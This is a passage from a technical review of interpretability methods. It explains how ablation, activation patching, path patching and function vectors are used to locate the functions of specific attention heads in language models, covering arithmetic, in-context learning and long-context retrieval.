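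Calling head 14 a head for the multiple-choice format may also be too broad, because ARC questions are multiple-choice too. The difference may be in how the model has to answer. Evaluation software usually lists the options for an MMLU question and asks for a letter, but for ARC it usually compares the probabilities of the full answers without listing them in the prompt. If Bair and colleagues used these standard settings, head 14 may help the model match an answer to its letter. Removing the head could then leave the model able to identify the right answer but unable to give its letter.

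Two other heads have similar effects. Removing head 16 in layer 0 of the 3B model lowers MMLU by 35.9 points and raises GSM8K by 0.3. In the 1B model, removing head 22 in layer 0 lowers MMLU by 21.3 points, to about chance, and leaves HellaSwag and ARC almost unchanged. Since removing either head 14 or head 16 alone lowers the 3B model's MMLU score to chance, neither can make up for the loss of the other. They may perform different steps of the same operation.

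Head 23's function is harder to identify. Removing the head ruins performance on MBPP but barely affects HumanEval, although both test Python programming. It also ruins performance on HellaSwag but not ARC, so the way the software compares answers doesn't explain the pattern either. The double dissociation makes it very unlikely that heads 14 and 23 have the same function, but it doesn't show what head 23 does.

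### Narrowing the name of the lost function

A selective loss still establishes something useful. If the effect replicates on new examples, the ablation has disrupted something that the harmed task depends on more than the spared task does. Let $N(T)$ be the set of operations that task $T$ requires. If the ablation disables a single operation $o$, the model has no substitute for it, and the tests are sensitive enough to register its loss, then

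$$o \in \bigcap_{T\,\in\,\text{harmed}} N(T) \;\setminus \bigcup_{T\,\in\,\text{spared}} N(T).$$

The lost operation is one that every harmed task requires and no spared task does. Testing another task narrows the candidates only if that task requires some of them and not others. MMLU and GSM8K differ in subject, length and answer format, so comparing them leaves many candidates. Comparing two versions of the same MMLU question, one answered with a letter and the other in words, leaves very few.

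The table lists contrasts that would test the proposed names for the mathematics heads and head 14. In each case, the experimenter should first check that the intact model does well on the new task.

| Heads removed | New task | If the score falls | If the score holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics heads | Write the expression that solves a word problem, without calculating it | The heads may also help to find the relevant numbers or plan the solution | The loss is closer to calculation |
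| Mathematics heads | Repeat the first or second number in "47 + 25" | The heads may fetch numbers for several purposes | Their role is more specific to combining numbers |
| Mathematics heads | Find a date in a passage | The heads' role extends beyond arithmetic | "Fetching operands" remains a plausible name |
| Head 14 | Answer MMLU questions in words, with no options shown | The model may have lost access to the knowledge | The knowledge is still available |
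| Head 14 | Give the letter of the option that contains a stated word | The loss concerns letters and options, even when no knowledge is needed | The loss depends on combining knowledge with the options |

The model's wrong answers can help describe a head's function more precisely. If head 14 links answers to letters, the model without it may choose the same letter for nearly every question. It would then score about 25%, as it would by guessing at random, so detecting this pattern requires counting how often the model chooses each letter.

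According to the operand account, each of the two mathematics heads fetches one of the numbers in a sum, head 21 the first and head 13 the second. If so, removing head 21 should make the model's answers depend much less on the first operand but still on the second, and removing head 13 should do the reverse. An experimenter can test this by changing one operand at a time and recording how the probabilities of the answers change. If removing either head makes the answers equally insensitive to both operands, the heads probably do something other than fetch one number each.

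## Testing whether the heads carry the function

When a model can't do sums after some heads are removed, it may be unable to fetch the numbers or unable to add them. Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing what the heads supply when they are present. They can keep the chosen heads and remove the rest, copy the heads' outputs from one prompt into another, or add the heads' average output to a prompt that doesn't demonstrate the task. All three methods test whether the heads are sufficient for the function, but their standards differ, so a head can pass one test and fail another.

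### Keeping only the chosen heads

A keep-only test removes every head except the chosen ones. Bair and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that performance was "quite poor", though they give no figures. They conclude that their task-specific heads are necessary but not sufficient, and that critical processing also happens elsewhere in the network.

This failure was almost inevitable for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, because the test also removes universal heads such as head 29 in layer 1, without which the model scores zero on plain arithmetic. The result rules out a self-contained circuit of five heads, but it is weak evidence against the narrower claim that those heads perform one step of the calculation.

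A fairer version of the test adds other components back in stages. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on protein sequences, first zeroed everything except a proposed set of attention components in two layers, then repeated the test with MLPs added to the set, and again with the full proposed circuit. If the attention components fail on their own, comparing the stages shows whether they lack the function or need other components for it to affect the output.

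Another option is to give the removed parts their values from a different input instead of zero. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, score such tests by the proportion of the behaviour that the kept parts explain:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\ell_S - \ell|}{\mathbb{E}\,|\ell_\varnothing - \ell|}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the intact model's loss on an input, $\ell_S$ is the loss when only the set $S$ keeps its proper values, and $\ell_\varnothing$ is the loss when nothing does.

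They warn that this score can be misleadingly high if the model is usually confident and right. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 0.1 on a question with two possible answers, and replacing everything makes it confidently wrong, with a loss of 10. If keeping five heads gives a loss of 1.0, those heads "explain" 91% of the behaviour, because keeping them prevents 9.0 of the 9.9 increase in loss. But guessing between the two answers would give a loss of only 0.69. Using the loss from guessing as the baseline is therefore safer.

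### Copying an output from one prompt to another

Activation patching changes only the output of the chosen heads and leaves the rest of the model in place. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". An experimenter can run the Louvre prompt but replace one component's output with its output on the Colosseum prompt. If the model now answers "Rome", that output was sufficient to restore the answer. Running the Colosseum prompt with the component's Louvre output tests whether its original output was necessary for the model to answer "Rome".

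Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark. A head that supplies the same steady vector whatever the text has nearly the same output on both, so patching it changes almost nothing. Patching therefore excludes many support components that look critical under zero ablation. However, it detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. To find the components that determine which fact the model recalls, Heimersheim and Nanda would instead compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".

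Patching can give opposite results for the same heads, depending on whether it corrupts or restores them. If two heads are both needed, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does nothing. If they are substitutes, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does nothing. An experimenter who only corrupts heads or only restores them will miss one of these arrangements.

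Restoring a single component can also bring back a behaviour that depends on several. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's initial vector breaks the behaviour, but only restoring the neuron brings it back. The neuron's restored value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so it includes the head's contribution. Components later in the chain therefore pass this test more easily.

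Patching is most informative when the hypothesis predicts an answer that neither prompt would give. For example, head 21 in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B may fetch the first number in a sum. An experimenter could run "47 + 25", whose answer is 72, and replace the head's output with its output from "31 + 60", whose answer is 91. If the head carries only the first number, the model should shift towards 31 + 25 = 56, but if it carries a finished sum, the model should shift towards 91. The shift may be partial, because other heads might still supply the 47.

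### Patching one route at a time

Patching a head affects every later component that uses its output. To isolate the connection between two heads, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their study of names in GPT-2 small. They replace the first head's output with its output on another prompt, hold all other heads at their original values, and record what the second head would compute from the altered input. They then rerun the original prompt, replacing only the second head's output with the recorded value. Any change in the answer comes from the first head's influence on the second, excluding routes through other heads.

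Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to whole sets of routes and used it to test the standard account of induction heads, in which an earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token's position. They trained a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, and identified two induction heads in the second layer. They kept the original values only on the routes into those heads that the account requires, and replaced the values on the other routes with values from a different text.

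The standard account explained 28.2% of what the two heads contribute. This rose to 48.6% when the researchers let all eight first-layer heads pass on information about the one relevant token at each step. The measure is strict because it counts any change in loss, up or down, as unexplained. Even so, knowing the right heads in a very small model did not fully explain what those heads use.

### Heads for abstract rules

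*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) combined patching with removal in Llama 3 70B. Each prompt contained two sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB, and the model had to complete a third. It did so correctly 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues proposed that three groups of heads do this in order. "Symbol abstraction heads" in the early layers mark tokens as A or B according to which ones repeat. "Symbolic induction heads" in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next. "Retrieval heads" in later layers then find the token that plays that role and copy it.

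To test the first two groups, they used pairs of prompts like these:

- "cup dog cup, tree lamp tree, pen shoe", which follows ABA
- "dog cup cup, lamp tree tree, shoe pen", which follows ABB

The right completion of both is "pen". If a head carries the symbol and not the word, copying its output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should make the model treat "pen shoe" as the start of an ABB sequence and answer "shoe". Since neither prompt has that answer, a head that only relayed the finished word would fail the test. The score for each head was

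$$s = (z^*_{\text{shoe}} - z^*_{\text{pen}}) - (z_{\text{shoe}} - z_{\text{pen}}),$$

where $z$ is a word's logit before patching and $z^*$ is its logit afterwards. Only a few heads had high scores, and they were in the expected layers and at the expected token positions.

The test for retrieval heads is less demanding. Both prompts follow the same rule, but the last two words are swapped, so the predicted answer is the second prompt's answer. A head could pass by looking up the word or by relaying a word an earlier head had found. The attention patterns favour the first explanation, because these heads attend directly to the word the model should copy.

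Yang and colleagues then removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that had the highest patching scores, and tested the model on prompts they had not used to choose the heads. For all three groups, the probability of the right answer fell quickly to zero. As a control, they removed the head with the lowest patching score in the same layer instead of each high-scoring head. They then had to remove almost all the heads to get the same effect.

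The controls were matched by layer, but they were the lowest-scoring heads rather than random ones. Such heads are probably less important than average, so they are easier to outperform than many random draws. Each experiment also used only 20 prompts. Still, patching and removal can fail in different ways, and here they identified the same heads. The patching test also checked for a specific wrong answer, which a general breakdown of the model would be unlikely to produce.

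Yang and colleagues call all three groups of heads necessary and sufficient, but the groups consist of largely different heads, so they can't each contain the whole function. "Sufficient" here means that changing a group's output changes the answer as predicted while the rest of the model works normally. A group can be necessary and sufficient in this sense while performing only one of three steps.

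### Function vectors

A more ambitious test tries to make a model perform a whole task that nothing in the prompt indicates. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied tasks that a model can infer from examples, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. They first looked for heads that carry information about which task the examples show.

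For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token over prompts with ten correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. Into these prompts they inserted one head's average output at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The heads with the largest average rise across tasks formed a set $A$. Adding up their average outputs for task $t$ gives the function vector,

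$$F_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar a_h^{\,t}.$$

Finally, they added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of new prompts, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average percent accuracy on six tasks. "No examples" means the prompt contained only the query.

| Model | Heads in the vector | Shuffled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
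| GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 of 2,816 | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 of 5,120 | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly after seeing ten examples, so 57.5% means that the vector reproduced a little over half of the answers GPT-J gets right with examples. The result for GPT-J also varied widely between tasks. Without examples, the vector for capitals reached 83.2% and the one for past tenses 19.7%.

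Selecting heads made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream at the same layer, accuracy without examples was only 9.5%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Across five sentence templates, GPT-J produced the opposite of a given word between 46.0% and 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector, compared with at most 2.7% without it. Damage to the model explains such transfer much less easily than it explains a falling score.

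Later work has connected function vectors to more specific mechanisms. On the ABA and ABB tasks, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between heads' scores as function-vector heads and their scores as symbolic induction heads, but only 0.13 between their scores as symbolic and ordinary induction heads. They conclude that function-vector heads and symbolic induction heads are essentially the same set, though they measured this only on two very similar rules. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes function vectors as robust across variations in the prompt. It applies the method to understanding negated sentences and tests the vector on sentences the model has not seen.

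### A signal that names the task

A function vector can make a model perform a task without containing the procedure for it. Adding the antonym vector to a prompt about "big" should produce "small", and adding it to a prompt about "hot" should produce "cold". Since the vector is the same in both cases, the difference between the answers must come from the rest of the model.

This follows from how Todd and colleagues build the vector. Write a head's output on task $t$ and query $x$ as

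$$a(t,x) = \mu + \tau_t + \rho_{t,x},$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all tasks, $\tau_t$ is what distinguishes this task from the others, and $\rho_{t,x}$ is what depends on the particular query. Averaging over many queries removes $\rho_{t,x}$ almost entirely. Only that last term could contain the answer to a particular query, so a successful transfer shows that the heads can identify the task. If the heads also help to work out the answer, this test can't detect it.

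Todd and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the vector's effects across layers. The vector has strong effects in the early and middle layers but almost none in the late ones. If it only pushed the output towards the right words, it should work in the late layers too. They infer that the vector activates components in the middle layers that carry out the task.

Antonyms provide an even simpler argument. Suppose that adding a fixed vector $d$ to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small", and that adding it again gave "big". Then

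$$\text{big} + d = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + d = \text{big},$$

so $2d = 0$, and the two words would have the same vector. No constant shift can turn every word into its opposite, so later non-linear steps must do the work.

The vectors nevertheless carry more than a list of likely answers. For antonyms, Todd and colleagues replaced the vector with one that promoted the same 100 words to the same degree, and accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. A replacement that matched the whole vocabulary reached 39.6%. Some vectors can also be added and subtracted to produce a vector for a combined task. To make GPT-J give the capital of the last country in a list, they added the vector for "copy the last item" to the one for "give the capital of the first", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The resulting vector gave 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when the model saw ten examples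 of the combined task. The same method failed for translating the last word into French, where the vector gave 6% accuracy, compared with 45% from examples.

Whether such heads localise a function depends on the function. Ten heads in GPT-J can carry the information that the task is to give antonyms. Knowledge of antonyms must be at least partly elsewhere, because the same heads also supply the vectors for tasks involving capitals, plurals and French.

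### Finding a function and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best way to change a function is to change the components where it is located. They used 652 facts that GPT-J outputs correctly, and studied MLP layers, not attention heads. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of patching. They added noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", then restored the MLP outputs in a few adjacent layers and measured how much of the probability of the right answer returned.

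They then edited the weights of one layer to make the model state a false fact, and compared the edit's success with the tracing result for that layer. In layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

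One reason may be that there was little variation left to explain, since edits achieved an average of over 96% of the largest possible improvement in every tested layer except the last. But tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variance when Hase and colleagues tried other measures of success, other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it.

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where a model carries a fact while it processes a sentence, which need not be the best place to change the model's output. They do not conclude that the method is wrong. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from several others, so the layer where an edit works need not be where the fact originated. They summarise the idea as "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do".

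Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. They chose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads whose outputs best distinguished truthful answers from false ones. Shifting those outputs in the "truthful" direction made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to random heads usually had little effect (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference).

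This apparently strong evidence depended on how they chose the edits. When they used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, editing random sets worked about as well as editing the selected one, and often nearly as well as editing every layer. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as the full edit, though none of the five heads was good at distinguishing truthful answers from false ones. If editing any one of a fifth of all heads can control truthfulness, then controlling it through a particular head doesn't show that truthfulness is located there.

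The criticism applies less strongly to patching and function vectors, because these use outputs that the heads produce, whereas a trained edit can introduce something new. Researchers should still compare the chosen heads with random ones. For a function vector, this means adding the average outputs of an equal number of random heads, scaled to the same length as the function vector.

### What each combination of results supports

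Removal and patching together give four possible results. The table applies when the experimenter replaces the heads' outputs with values that preserve their usual average, so that a drop in performance reflects missing information.

| Removal stops the function | Patching changes the answer as predicted | What this supports | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The function depends on information in these heads, and nothing else replaces it | The heads perform one step, or relay the result of an earlier one |
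| Yes | No | The heads supply something necessary, but it does not determine the answer alone | They provide one of several inputs that have to change together |
| No | Yes | The heads carry enough information to change the answer | A backup carries it too, or the model can use the signal but normally doesn't |
| No | No | There is no sign that the heads matter on these prompts | They matter jointly with heads outside the set |

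The first row comes closest to localised encoding but does not establish it. To show that heads perform a step and don't just relay its result, the experimenter has to find where the result first appears. In the "Nobel Peace" example, restoring the neuron restores the behaviour but restoring either of its inputs alone does not, so the neuron must combine them. In a real model, the earliest component that can restore the behaviour alone is a good candidate for where the necessary information is combined. If a component earlier than the chosen heads passes the same test, the heads probably just relay the result.

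The second row requires testing the heads together with their likely partners, and the third requires removing suspected backups. A different pair of prompts may give a different result for heads in the fourth row.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a broader pattern of evidence for a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The ablation results for the mathematics heads of Llama 3.1 8B already carry over to a second test, and the experiment with "31 + 60" would add evidence from patching. If the answer changed to 56, the experimenter could say that head 21 carries the first number in a sum.

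## Applying the tests to in-context learning, retrieval and refusal

Learning a task from examples, finding a fact in a long document and refusing a harmful request are much broader functions than fetching the numbers in a sum. Yet researchers have claimed that each depends mostly on a small share of a model's heads. The evidence for these claims varies widely. In-context learning has the most careful removal experiments, removing heads causes the largest losses in retrieval, and the results for refusal partly contradict one another.

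### Two measures of in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* proposed in 2022 that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in language models. In small models with one to three attention layers, these heads appeared during training just as the models began to use context better, and removing them weakened that ability.

The 2022 work measured in-context learning on ordinary text, by how much better a model predicts a token late in a passage than one near the start. If $\bar\ell_i$ is the average loss on the $i$-th token, the measure is

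$$D = \bar\ell_{50} - \bar\ell_{500}.$$

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call $D$ the token-loss difference. They point out that most researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean performing a task after seeing a few examples, and measure it by accuracy. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model that can't infer a task from examples can still lower its loss on late tokens by copying names and phrases that recur in a long document.

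The token-loss difference can also stay the same when the model is seriously damaged. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.2 on the 50th token and 2.7 on the 500th, so $D$ is 0.5. Removing one set of heads raises the losses to 3.3 and 3.1, and $D$ falls to 0.2. Removing a different set instead raises the losses to 4.2 and 3.7, so the model predicts both tokens much worse, but $D$ is still 0.5.

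Accuracy with examples in the prompt has a different weakness, because it includes whatever the model could do without them. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used mean ablation on 1% or 3% (about 31) of the heads in Llama 3 8B, and tested the model with and without examples. The table shows percent accuracy on BoolQ and on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

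| Test | Examples in the prompt | Intact | Without 3% of heads, induction | Without 3% of heads, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0 | 77.8 | 75.7 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ | 10 | 79.6 | 69.9 | 75.6 |
| RTE | 0 | 71.1 | 66.4 | 71.5 |
| RTE | 10 | 79.3 | 67.8 | 74.9 |

With ten examples, removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads on both tests. But the benefit of the examples is the difference between the two rows for each test. On RTE, the examples added 8.2 points in the intact model, 1.4 after induction heads were removed and 3.4 after random heads were removed, so removing random heads also eliminated more than half of the benefit.

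On BoolQ, the intact model gained only 1.8 points from the examples, so the 9.7-point loss from removing its induction heads can't be just a loss of in-context learning. Without those heads, the model did 5.8 points worse with examples than with no examples. The examples seem to have interfered with the damaged model's performance, which is a different failure from not learning from them.

### Separating induction heads from function-vector heads

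Yin and Steinhardt suspected that earlier removals of induction heads had also removed function-vector heads, whose outputs carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. They compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they had the model read 50 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. For the function-vector score, they used Todd and colleagues' test, which inserts a head's average output into prompts with shuffled answers.

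The top 2% of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models no head was on both lists, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. Yet in most models the function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score would therefore also remove many function-vector heads.

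To separate the effects of the two kinds of heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed the highest-ranked induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads by mean ablation. To measure accuracy, they gave the model ten examples of each of 19 tasks they had not used to calculate the function-vector scores.

Removing induction heads without this precaution lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did. With the precaution, the two had about the same effect in models above one billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Induction and function-vector heads mattered about equally in the smallest model, but the gap between them widened with model size.

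The token-loss difference reversed the order. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the choice of measure explains most of the conflict with the 2022 claim.

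The accuracy results held when the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zero, or with the output of another randomly chosen head, so an unusual replacement value is unlikely to have caused the loss. Function-vector heads also pass a partial sufficiency test, because adding their average outputs to prompts with shuffled answers restored most of the accuracy in most of the 12 models.

The comparison still favours function-vector heads in one respect. Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on answers to prompts with examples, which is close to what the accuracy test measures. But they selected induction heads by where those heads attend in random text. Using separate tasks for selection and testing doesn't remove this advantage. A fairer comparison would rank induction heads by how much removing them harms copying.

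The precaution also becomes weaker as more heads are removed. In a model with 1,024 heads, it protects about 20 heads of the other kind, while the largest removal includes about 200 heads. So many heads that rank just below the top 2% on both scores could be in both sets.

Finally, induction heads might be able to substitute for function-vector heads. Removing both sets together would test this.

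In training snapshots of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which later declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that later became induction heads.

They conjecture that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores did considerable harm, which counts against the alternative that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. Removing heads from a trained model shows only which heads it depends on after training. Induction heads may have been necessary for function-vector heads to develop, and testing that would require suppressing induction heads during training.

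### The same comparison in grown and looped models

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) extended the comparison to two other ways of building a deep model. A grown model starts with a few layers and copies some of them at intervals during training, and the copies then develop independently. A looped model runs the same block of layers more than once for every token.

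Kapl and colleagues' main experiment compared an ordinary model with three billion parameters and 36 layers, a model grown from four layers to 36, and a looped model with 28 distinct layers. The looped model applied eight of its layers twice, so it also performed 36 layers of computation. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The researchers then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by mean ablation, again sparing the top heads of the other kind.

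The pattern that Yin and Steinhardt had found appeared in all three models. Removing function-vector heads harmed performance on tasks with ten examples more, while removing induction heads harmed the token-loss difference more. Removing larger fractions of the induction heads, however, harmed the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures.

How the grown model developed may help explain this. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. Growth copied those two heads into later layers, where the copies continued to train. The study included only one model of each type at each size, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance in training.

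Kapl and colleagues also removed 9% of the heads and measured the loss at every position in passages of 4,096 tokens. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount after the early tokens. Removing induction heads did less harm at first, but the harm grew with position. In the grown and looped models, it eventually exceeded the harm from removing function-vector heads, while in the ordinary model it remained smaller.

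In the ordinary model, the token-loss difference makes induction heads look more important than function-vector heads, although removing function-vector heads harms the prediction of late tokens more. Much of that harm is present at both the 50th and the 500th token, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels it out. Experimenters who report the token-loss difference should therefore also report the two losses.

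Removing function-vector heads also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, even where the text contains no examples of a task, so these heads can't be entirely specific to learning tasks from examples. They may identify something more general, such as the kind of text the model is reading, or they may also perform other functions.

So which heads matter for in-context learning depends on what the model has to do. Function-vector heads matter most for performing a task from examples, at least in models above one billion parameters. Induction heads matter for using a long passage to predict the next token and for copying repeated text. The 2022 claim is reasonable for the ability measured in that work but does not extend to learning tasks from examples.

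### Heads that copy from long texts

To answer a question about a long document, a model has to find a few relevant words among thousands. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a needle-in-a-haystack test to look for the heads that do this. They hid a sentence, the needle, in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that the needle answers. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day in San Francisco.

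They counted a needle token as copied by a head if the head attended to it more than to any other token at the moment when the model produced the same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copied, the head's retrieval score is

$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

In each model, only about 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1. Related models shared these heads. Scores in a base model and its further-trained versions had a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between unrelated models. Retrieval heads therefore seem to form during the main stage of training and remain after further training.

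Wu and colleagues then disabled the highest-scoring heads and tested the models on new needles. With 50 heads disabled, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Disabling random heads had a much smaller effect. The damaged models still wrote fluently but invented their answers, such as a recommendation to go to the beach. This suggests that they had lost access to the text but could still produce language.

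When fewer heads were removed, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. Wu and colleagues describe the heads as compensating for one another, but a model would also give partial answers if each head always copied only part of the needle. If the heads do compensate, the remaining ones must copy more after the removal than before, which an experimenter could check by recalculating their scores.

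To see whether other functions survived, Wu and colleagues disabled retrieval heads in Mistral 7B and tested it on MMLU, GSM8K and MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Disabling the heads had little effect when the model answered immediately, but a large one when it wrote out its reasoning first. They suggest that immediate answers come mostly from knowledge stored in the model, while the model has to refer back to the question when it writes out its reasoning.

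That explanation is plausible for MMLU but less convincing for GSM8K. Models of this size rarely solve word problems without writing out the steps, so the score for immediate answers had little room to fall. The losses with written reasoning also show that retrieval heads help the model use details from a question of a few sentences, not just from long documents.

### Heads that retrieve by meaning

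The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues detects only heads that copy literally. Suppose a long text mentions that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the model is asked which character lives in France. The answer is "Yuki", but a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write information that favours "Yuki". That head would score zero, because the token it attends to differs from the one the model produces.

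Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score heads by what they write instead. Their method, LOCOS, calculates how much each head adds directly to the logit of the right token by attending to each position in the text. In the notation for a head's output, position $i$ contributes

$$\phi_i = \alpha_{t,i}\,(v_i W_O) \cdot u_y,$$

where $u_y$ is the vector that the model's final matrix uses to score the right token $y$. A position contributes a lot only if the head attends to it and the information copied from there favours the answer.

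A head might also favour the answer wherever it attends, for example because the answer is a common word. LOCOS therefore subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of other text. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a context of $N$, the score is

$$S = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{needle}} \phi_i \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{i \,\notin\, \text{needle}} \phi_i.$$

In an illustration from the paper, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text adds 4.7 to the right answer's logit through one head. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total, or about 0.23 per 12 tokens. The head's score is the difference between 4.7 and 0.23, or about 4.5.

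Gema and colleagues tested the method on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few or no words with the needle. They disabled the chosen heads in six models and measured ROUGE-L, which here is the share of the right answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order. None of the 800 test prompts had been used to choose the heads. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, where 50 heads are about 4% of the total.

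| Heads disabled | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 5 by LOCOS | 0.321 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by attention to the needle, compared with other text | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by literal copying | 0.292 |
| Random heads, up to 50 | 0.358 to 0.402 |

Disabling 50 LOCOS heads also reduced the score to nearly zero in four of the other models, and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B. Selecting heads by attention alone also worked well in some models, and in Gemma 3 27B it produced more damaging sets of 20 and 50 heads than LOCOS did. Considering what a head writes therefore makes the search more reliable across models, but doesn't always produce a more damaging set.

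One could object that the result is circular, because LOCOS chooses heads that raise the logit of the right answer, so disabling them is bound to lower it. As a control, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores and found almost no effect. They argue that these heads also favour the right answer, but use information from outside the needle, so the location of the information must matter.

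This only partly answers the objection. A head can also score negative because it lowers the answer's logit when it attends to the needle, and disabling such a head should help the model answer, if it has any effect. A stricter control would disable heads that add as much to the answer's logit as the LOCOS heads do, but by attending to the rest of the text.

### How specific is the loss of retrieval?

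Gema and colleagues disabled the same heads and tested three abilities that don't require finding anything in a long text: naming the country a city is in, answering well-known factual questions, and solving sums such as "47 + 23". All three stayed close to normal, which is good evidence that the model could still understand a question, recall facts and write an answer.

The mathematics heads of Llama 3.1 8B seem to fetch the numbers in a sum. Disabling retrieval heads did not damage arithmetic in the models that Gema and colleagues tested, so in those models, at least, fetching a number from a short sum and finding a fact in a long document probably depend on different heads.

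The control questions differ from NoLiMa in length as well as in what they require. They are one sentence long, while the NoLiMa prompts contain between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. If disabling the heads made the model unable to handle any long prompt, it would fail NoLiMa and pass all three controls. Placing "47 + 23" after 5,000 tokens of irrelevant text would show whether the model fails because of the prompt's length or because of what NoLiMa requires.

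Reading the replies would also help show whether the model had broken down. A model that wrote nonsense would score exactly zero, but so could an otherwise intact model that missed the needle, since it may have no other way to know the name.

The damage extends beyond the benchmark that Gema and colleagues used to choose the heads. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires the model to track objects through a long story. The results were less consistent in other models. Across two benchmarks and six models, removing LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of 12 cases. Removing heads that copy literally did more damage on MuSiQue in both Gemma models and in OLMo 3.1 32B.

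Literal retrieval also declined in five of the six models, though more slowly than retrieval by meaning. Some of the LOCOS heads therefore probably help with both kinds of retrieval, and the heads as a group are not a separate system for understanding meaning.

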